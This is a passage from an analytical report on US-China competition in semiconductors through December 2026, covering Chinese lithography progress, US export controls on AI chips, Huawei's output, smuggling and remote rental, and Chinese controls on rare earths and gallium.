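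Langdao expects to need three to five years to commercialise its source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Even with a commercial light source, China would still need the mirrors, the moving stages, the masks and the light-sensitive film, for which Chinese research has barely begun.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, and other Korean experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn suggests that China is showing its work this early to persuade Washington and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Laboratories that depend on state money also need to show results. A demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the machine would work in a factory, although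 it shows where the money is going.

### What the June forecast got right and wrong

A month before the news about Aishengna, AI Futures Project forecast that China would reach commercial-scale immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. Its milestone was the use of Chinese machines for large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters, but a handful of machines in testing at 28 nm does not meet that milestone. The forecast also did not say "at the earliest", since its range began in 2032.

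The forecasters reached their dates in two ways. They measured how long the world's chip industry took to get from first work on a technology to commercial use, and added that to the year China started work on it. They also matched China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and assumed that China would take as long as ASML did to advance from there.

| Method | DUV for 7 nm chips in large-scale use | EUV for 5 nm chips in large-scale use |
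|---|---|---|
| Time the whole industry took | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Time ASML took from a similar machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

The forecast assumed that Yuliangsheng would begin mass production in 2027, but the July news suggests that Aishengna, with Yuliangsheng's engineers, started about a year sooner. The forecasters had compared Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's technology in 2007, and expected the mass-produced machine to resemble the NXT:1950i that ASML shipped in 2009. ASML took six years to get from the 1950i to a machine capable of 7 nm production, and TSMC was selling 7 nm chips three years after that. Counting from 2026 instead of 2027 moves the forecast from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035, if the new machine matches the 1950i.

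The July news does not affect one weakness in the forecast, which treats ASML's pace as a measure of how hard the work is. That pace also depended on demand from ASML's customers. No chipmaker wanted to make 7 nm chips in 2009, so ASML had no reason to hurry. China wants them now, knows which designs succeeded and has a state willing to pay for failures. However, China does not have the world's best chipmakers and suppliers to work with, as ASML did.

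Analysts at the bank UBS are more optimistic about China's DUV machines but not about EUV. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), they expect China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years and think an EUV machine is unlikely within ten. The UBS date for DUV is compatible with the mid-2030s only if the machines make 28 nm chips at first, rather than 7 nm chips from the start.

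### From a prototype to a production machine

ASML's own history shows how much work remains after a machine first produces light.

| Milestone | ASML's EUV machines | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration machine | 2006 | By 2025 | Early 2025, light only |
| Testing at a chipmaker | From late 2010 | From 2025 | Not reached |
| First machine intended for volume production | 2017 | 2026, still in testing | Not reached |
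| Chips for sale in volume | 2019 | None reported | Not reached |

ASML spent most of the years between its demonstration machines and the first chips for sale making the machine dependable. A production tool has to align chip layers with the same precision on thousands of wafers, run for most of the week and keep up with the machines around it. Engineers find the faults only by running wafers in a working factory, so a toolmaker needs a chipmaker that will tolerate stoppages and spoiled wafers. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase likewise said that Aishengna's first machines have yet to prove their yield, speed and reliability.

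In 2011, SMEE sold its first krypton fluoride machine, an early type of DUV, 20 years after ASML shipped its own. If Aishengna's machine matches ASML's 1950i, it comes 17 years after ASML's. On this rough measure, China would have gained three years in fifteen, so Wohlforth's argument that balancing can fail against a large enough lead still fits lithography better than most technologies. Meanwhile, ASML has been shipping an EUV machine with a higher NA, which prints still finer lines, to TSMC and Intel for trials, as Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes.

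A sensible threshold for the indicator's failure would be a Chinese chipmaker using Chinese EUV machines for a full year to make chips that it sells in volume. The machines would also have to work without imported parts or film that another government could withhold. A first wafer from the Shenzhen prototype would be important, but it would not meet this threshold. By this standard the indicator holds in December 2026, and on the forecasts above it will probably hold into the late 2030s.

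However, the indicator covers only EUV and later technology, so it would miss large gains China could make with older technology. If SMIC could buy enough domestic immersion machines for 7 nm production, it could add capacity for AI chips without Dutch export licences. The chips would be less efficient than TSMC's, but the Netherlands and the United States would lose much of their power to limit how many China makes. This could happen years before a Chinese EUV machine is ready.

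### The fight over servicing

Until then, China's advanced chips depend on ASML machines that are already in the country and need spare parts and maintenance. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, and servicing the machines they already have. Allies would have 150 days to adopt the same rules. If they refused, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

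The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, or roughly €9 billion. In December Congress put the MATCH Act into its annual defence bill, and Sjoerdsma went to Washington to lobby against it (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). The dispute fits the expectation that Washington will widen its controls until allies object, though the Dutch have so far objected only in words.

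A servicing ban would hurt China more than any restriction since the EUV block. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring outside engineers and collecting parts for older ASML machines, but they would probably lose output. The ban would also give them a reason to use Aishengna's machines in production. Their reluctance to do so has held back Chinese lithography for two decades, because toolmakers could not find and fix faults without running wafers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that limits on sales would make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. Dassen has sales to protect, but SMEE's failure to find customers while ASML's machines were available supports his warning.

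## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The lithography controls limit the chips China can make. Since October 2022 the United States has also limited the AI chips China can buy, and it has changed those rules far more often. In 2025 it stopped sales of one Nvidia accelerator to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then agreed to allow sales of a chip more than six times as powerful. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping China the data-centre chips it was licensed to sell there, and the United States had extended its rules to Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

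### How the controls work

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by length puts different chips on one scale. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

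A company that wants to send China a chip above the performance threshold must apply for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS can presume that it will refuse, or it can judge each application on its merits. The US government can therefore loosen the controls by changing how BIS reviews applications, without changing the threshold.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they are made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Without the rule, TSMC, which makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, could ship them straight to China. Nearly all advanced chips fall under the rule because every advanced foundry depends on American tools. The version for AI chips originally covered chips bound for China, and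 since 2025 it has covered every destination. Foreign companies have a strong reason to comply because BIS can cut them off from the American machines and parts they need.

The rule works less well when a foundry does not know who its real customer is. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei still stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made AI processor dies (unpackaged chips), according to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis in The Decoder.

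### From the first ban to the November 2026 rule

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection speed test and added one based on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 fell just below a secondary threshold of 2,400. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which makes it useful for running trained models.

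In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It also covered the parameters of some AI models. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

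In April 2025 the new administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It reversed course three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and in August it announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the proceeds. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October. In December he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory.

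BIS put this into effect in January 2026 by reviewing applications for such chips case by case. BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* lists the conditions: an outside laboratory must test the chips, China may receive no more than half the number sold to American customers, and buyers may not use them for military purposes.

Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026, while Trump was preparing for more talks with Xi, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly three racks of Nvidia's newer B300. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get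 a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts most sales there to companies headquartered in America. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but brought back, for those five countries, the kind of licensing the administration had rejected 18 months earlier.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

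Huawei designs China's leading AI accelerators, the Ascend line, and increasingly relies on SMIC to make the processors. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, the newest model, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100. The table gives Epoch's median estimates of output, using the H100 as the unit of computing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
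| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Computing power, 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

Measured by rated chip speed, Huawei's output in 2026 is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and would be 6 per cent at the most favourable end of Epoch's range. Huawei's chips probably achieve less of their rated speed than Nvidia's because its software is less mature. But some AI work depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory, and by that measure Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's instead of about 1 per cent.

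High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM packaged beside an accelerator's processor, also limits how many AI chips China can produce. SMIC can make enough processors. SemiAnalysis estimated its capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It thought Ascend production would need at most 20,000 a month. But Chinese companies made very little HBM before 2026. They bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026.

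Epoch expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half will use slower ordinary memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly, from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to a forecast 100,000 in 2028.

More memory alone will not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte, so its lead in total processing power is about 200 to one. Epoch expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Huawei's supply improves, but it expects the ratio of processing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 because SMIC cannot match the newer manufacturing processes that TSMC uses for Nvidia. Nvidia's total lead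 would then be about 100 to one. Even in an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would produce no more than 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

If Epoch is right, American officials have both underestimated and overestimated production of Huawei's Ascend chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in 2025 that China could make at most 200,000 that year (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Epoch's figure is four times as high, partly because it includes processors from TSMC. In December 2025 a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a news report that White House officials expected output of one Ascend model, the 910C, to reach "a few million" in 2026. Epoch expects about 430,000 of that model.

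### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies have also obtained Nvidia chips illegally. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of this and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

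The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines the results of two methods and puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

One method starts from reported cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up, assuming that journalists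 and prosecutors have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, which gives a median estimate of 530,000.

The other method estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. The resulting estimate is 700,000 chips, but the inputs are very uncertain. The range for one dealer's annual sales is about 200 to 12,000 chips.

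The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch's estimate of 169,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch used part of CNAS's model. Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling on this route alone.

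### Chips rented abroad

American rules stopped Nvidia from sending its best chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent them instead of smuggling them. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy the chips and sell a Chinese customer access over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in this way, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs* relayed a report that ByteDance had set aside $7 billion for a year of such rentals. ByteDance denied the report.

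A rented chip gives Washington more leverage than a smuggled one because the data centre's owner can end the contract. Chinese companies seem to have understood this. Carnegie thinks they probably preferred data centres outside the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home, an advantage that Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The administration's November rule did much the same by regulation. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled in the rule's first two weeks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and keep running finished models overseas. If they do, Chinese developers will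 have less computing power than they have now, but the United States will be somewhat less able to monitor them and cut them off.

### Denial or a protected market

Supporters of strict controls say the controls widen the gap in computing power and buy time. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) argued that developers with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments, and that China cannot make enough chips or good enough ones. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Adding its median estimate for smuggled chips raises this to about 8 per cent. Dealers in China can charge one and a half to two times the normal price for smuggled servers, so their customers evidently do not consider Huawei's chips an adequate substitute.

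Critics argue that the controls have given Huawei a protected market. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI computing power before the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company's share had fallen to zero, while Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House, led on this subject by its AI adviser David Sacks, argued that selling American chips to China would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser who testified against sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, called that idea a "fantasy".

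The critics' case is most convincing on software. Programmers have spent years adapting AI models to Nvidia's software, CUDA, and reporting its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has had far less use. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. A laboratory that cannot go back to Nvidia has to keep working with Huawei until the problems are fixed, which benefits every later Huawei customer.

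The argument that Nvidia's sales in China would take business from Huawei is weaker for now. Huawei's sales are limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than a lack of customers. Chinese developers want more computing power than domestic companies can supply, so Huawei could probably sell every Ascend chip it made in 2026 even if Nvidia's H200 were on the market. American sales would add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. This could change towards 2030, once CXMT makes HBM in large quantities and Huawei has to find buyers for many more chips.

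American companies have not suffered as much as they feared. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion when Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and expected to lose $8 billion of revenue in the following quarter, according to Alpha Spread. But it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ended in October 2026. That was twice as much as a year earlier, and only about 2 per cent of it came from licensed chips for China. Comparing one company's results over time cannot isolate the effect of the controls, because demand for AI rose so quickly in the same period. The results do show that Nvidia could replace its lost Chinese customers while chips were scarce, but the same controls would cost it more in a slump.

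### What happened when Washington allowed sales

Washington twice reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia, which tested the protected-market argument. If American controls had kept Nvidia out, Chinese companies should have started buying again. Washington began granting H20 licences in July 2025, but Chinese officials then pressed companies to stop buying the chips and asked whether they were secure (Fortune, 2025). Beijing had some reason to ask, because Americans had been discussing whether to build tracking devices and "kill switches" into exported chips. Nvidia reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter that ended in July.

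The H200 sold better, but sales were still slow. By May 2026 BIS had approved more than ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). In July Kessler told Congress that China had received "very few" of the chips (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). The first shipments made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for that quarter (TNW, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026).

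Sales of licensed chips to China rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter. At about $30,000 each, that would buy 80,000 H200s. This number is trivial for Nvidia but substantial next to Huawei's entire 2026 output, which averages about 220,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. Beijing seems to have been rationing American chips, letting in enough to relieve the shortage but not enough to take over the market again.

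On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China, although it still had the US government's permission (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) ("Nvidia stops selling H200 chips to China; third-quarter results beat expectations") attributed the halt to new managers who were much more cautious about China. Chief executive Jensen Huang had left the company that month amid scrutiny of how its chips reached China, and he returned before the end of the month.

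These events count against the idea that Washington could weaken Huawei just by selling more chips to China. Once Beijing limits imports, Huawei is protected from American competition even without American export controls. The events also support the expectation that China will pay for its own chips even when American ones are better. The smuggling shows that Chinese companies would have bought more from Nvidia if the state had not held them back.

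The timing gives mixed evidence on whether the controls pushed China to replace American chips. Huawei released CANN, its AI chip software, in 2018, four years before the controls, so its effort did not begin with them. But Beijing restricted Nvidia purchases only after Washington had cut off the H20 and shown that it might do so again, and Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) when a cut-off seemed near. Critics may therefore be right that American controls created a protected market for Chinese chips, but wrong that renewed American sales would undo it.

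Chinese balancing has not yet reduced Nvidia's lead. Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times the arithmetic speed of its Chinese rival's to 17.5 times by 2027. For now, this favours Wohlforth's expectation that a large enough gap defeats a challenger's efforts. CXMT's output of usable HBM in 2028 will be a better test, because it depends on factories that China is building now.

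### Why Washington might sell its leverage

Structural realists expect states to care about relative gains, meaning whether the other side of a deal gains more than they do. Waltz argued that states must consider this, since a rival can turn a larger gain into power. On that reasoning, the H200 sales look like a mistake. The US government's 25 per cent of $2.4 billion is $600 million, far too little to affect American power, while China received chips that it could not make in sufficient numbers.

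The sale makes more sense if US leverage over China will weaken with time. Epoch expects that in late 2028 Huawei will have a chip close to Nvidia's B200, which is more powerful than the H200. Permission to buy an H200 will be worth little by then, so a government that expects this has a reason to sell while it can still get a good price. The United States may also want something other than money. Trump announced the H200 decision less than two months after meeting Xi, and China's control of rare earths gave it something valuable to offer in return. And the United States can sell some chips without giving up much of its lead, since 80,000 H200s have about 0.3 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship in 2026.

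All of these explanations are compatible with a state that seeks relative advantage, so neither selling nor refusing to sell could contradict the theory. The theory also treats the state as a single actor, but several groups have shaped American policy on chips. Congress wanted tighter controls while the White House was approving sales. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, even though BIS has to enforce it. Nvidia lobbied for years to sell to China and then stopped selling when it had permission. Beijing behaved much more as Waltz would expect, accepting a shortage of computing power to keep a domestic supplier.

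## China's controls on rare earths and other minerals

American export controls work because China cannot yet replace what the United States and its allies withhold. But China has similar leverage over some of the materials used in chips, chipmaking machines and data centres. It processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and produces 99 per cent of its gallium, according to Akimitsu's study of concentration along the AI supply chain (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). None of Muhanna's four indicators covers minerals, so the United States could meet them all and still need China's permission to buy an essential material.

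### From licences to a ban

In August 2023 Beijing began requiring government approval for exports of gallium and germanium, according to Trivium China's *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US* (2024). The rule applied to every country. On 2 December 2024 Washington announced new controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and Beijing responded the next day. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) stopped exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. It also banned sales to American military users of any dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* describes this as the first time China had aimed mineral controls at the United States alone or used them in direct response to technology controls.

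American buyers could try to get round the ban by ordering through another country. The notice therefore made anyone, anywhere, legally liable for passing the banned Chinese materials on to an American organisation.

### The rare-earth rules of 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. The resulting shortages threatened production at American and European factories, according to Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026).

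On 29 September BIS extended its trade blacklists to any company at least half-owned by companies already on them. China announced much wider controls ten days later, as Cui notes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), borrowed several features of American law, including a 50 per cent ownership rule. It also covered foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign chips made with American tools.

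The notice also covered foreign-made magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, the blocks of metal that chipmakers use to deposit thin films. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export these if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The equivalent American threshold is normally 25 per cent.

Chinese officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, advanced memory chips, or the equipment and materials to produce either. TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML all make products in these categories. A complete EUV machine probably would not have needed a licence, because it costs more than $200 million and would have had to contain over $200,000 of the listed rare earths to reach the threshold. But a supplier sending ASML a motor for the machine could have needed one.

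A companion measure, Notice 62, restricted exports of the know-how for mining and refining rare earths.

### What the truce leaves in force

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce when they met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. Beijing suspended Notice 61 on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, so Beijing has never enforced them. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that Beijing extended the suspension by two months on 9 November 2026, a day before it was due to expire.

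| Chinese control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all countries (2023) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users (2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, some processing technology and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

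The truce therefore covers only part of the system. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that exporters still need case-by-case licences for dysprosium and terbium, so Beijing can slow deliveries without announcing a new measure. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the latest gallium extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension lasts only two months, so a ban remains a near-term threat while the two governments negotiate.

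### Where the minerals go

TSMC could still make the processors in AI accelerators if it lost access to gallium, because those processors are made mainly of silicon. But gallium compounds are used in the lasers that send data between servers and in efficient power-supply chips. Germanium is used in optical fibre and some high-speed chips. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) lists flame retardants and batteries among the uses of antimony, and battery anodes as a main use of graphite. Data centres keep large batteries as backup for power cuts.

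Rare earths matter more for the equipment in chip factories than for the chips. The motors that position wafers in lithography machines use rare-earth magnets, and chipmakers use rare-earth compounds to protect the inside of etching chambers from plasma. In data centres, the same kind of magnet moves the arms of hard disk drives and turns cooling fans.

### How Akimitsu measures concentration

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, puts each layer of the AI supply chain on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The formula is

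HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each *s* is one participant's share of the market, written as a fraction. A single supplier with the whole market gives 10,000, and a large number of tiny ones gives a figure near zero. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Suppose three companies have 57, 22 and 21 per cent of a market. The squares of their shares are 0.3249, 0.0484 and 0.0441, which add up to 0.4174. Multiplying by 10,000 gives an HHI of 4,174. This matches Akimitsu's figure for high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, here 2.4.

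The first two columns of figures below come from Akimitsu. The last is a rough recalculation that groups companies by home country, using the shares Akimitsu reports.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI as published | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (top company) | About 1,150 | About 5,400 |
| Cloud | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | At least 3,900 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top company) | 4,174 | About 6,600 |
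| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | At least 8,100 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply from the finished model back towards the raw materials, and that regulators have paid most attention to the least concentrated end. The published figures show this rise, but they count companies in the first five rows and countries in the last three. Gallium is more than eight times as concentrated as the use of AI models on these figures, but less than twice as concentrated when both are counted by country. Akimitsu acknowledges the difference and reports that the concentration index for developers of frontier models was over 5,000 by country but about 500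 by company.

The slope exists, but it is much less steep than it appears, and it depends on which minerals are included. Copper mining, which Akimitsu also measures, scores 1,206, lower than cloud computing.

Some of the inputs only approximate what Akimitsu wanted to measure. The model figure comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, so it leaves out everyone who uses a company's own app. The cloud figure is based on revenue instead of computing capacity. The packaging figure covers only CoWoS, TSMC's own method.

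Akimitsu squares only the shares that a source reports separately, so each index is a minimum. For packaging, rare earths and graphite, the index is the square of the leader's share alone, so a 90 per cent share gives 8,100 and a 93 per cent share gives 8,649. The index therefore adds no information about those markets beyond the share itself, and it magnifies any error in that share. If China's true share of rare-earth processing were 85 per cent, the index would fall to 7,225.

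### Why losing the supply is worse than paying more

The HHI measures how few suppliers there are. To measure how much damage they could do, Akimitsu uses an input's share of the cost of the finished product, θ = *px*/*C*, where *p* is the input's price, *x* the amount used and *C* the product's total cost. A small rise in the input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to θ. Suppose gallium makes up 0.1 per cent of a component's cost. If the price of gallium rises tenfold and the manufacturer uses the same amount, the component costs only 0.9 per cent more. But if the manufacturer cannot get gallium, it cannot make the component.

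Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing the input. Electricity is a partial exception, because it is the largest cost of running a model once the hardware is installed.

China's power is also limited because buyers who barely notice a tenfold price rise can afford to pay smugglers, middlemen or a new producer. Beijing therefore has to police the ban well beyond its borders. Buyers can also afford to stockpile. The world produced about 909 tonnes of gallium in 2025, which even at $2,000 a kilogram would cost about $1.8 billion, less than a tenth of the average cost of one of TSMC's planned Arizona plants. Akimitsu recommends stockpiles mainly for cobalt ore, tungsten and processed rare earths, but they would be cheap for gallium too.

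### Refineries more than deposits

Rare earths are a Chinese chokepoint mostly because of the mines and refineries China has built. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to compare the concentration of reserves, meaning ore that companies could profitably extract at current prices, with the concentration of mining and refining.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining | China's share of reserves | China's share of refining |
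|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | Under 10% | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 32% | 93% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 1.3% | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 52% | 90% |

Refining is the most concentrated stage for all four. Gallium has no deposits of its own, so refiners recover it as a by-product of making alumina, the material smelted into aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc plants could supply five times as much gallium as the world now produces.

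Western companies have mostly stayed out of refining because a new refinery would have to compete with Chinese ones that already have customers and experience. A Chinese refiner can also cut its prices until a newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Akimitsu argues that governments could make new refineries worth financing by guaranteeing purchases or a minimum price.

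Geology still gives China some advantage in rare earths, since it has about half the world's reserves. Magnets made without rare earths are only about a tenth as strong as the best ones, and recyclers recover less than 5 per cent of old magnets. Manufacturers have had more success using less, cutting the amount of rare earths in each unit by nearly 30 per cent since 2010.

### What the new projects have delivered

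American and allied projects have so far produced little refined metal. Since the 2023 controls, companies have announced plans to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. These plans had made no visible difference by 2025. The world outside China produced only about 9 tonnes of gallium that year, and the gallium index was higher than in 2020.

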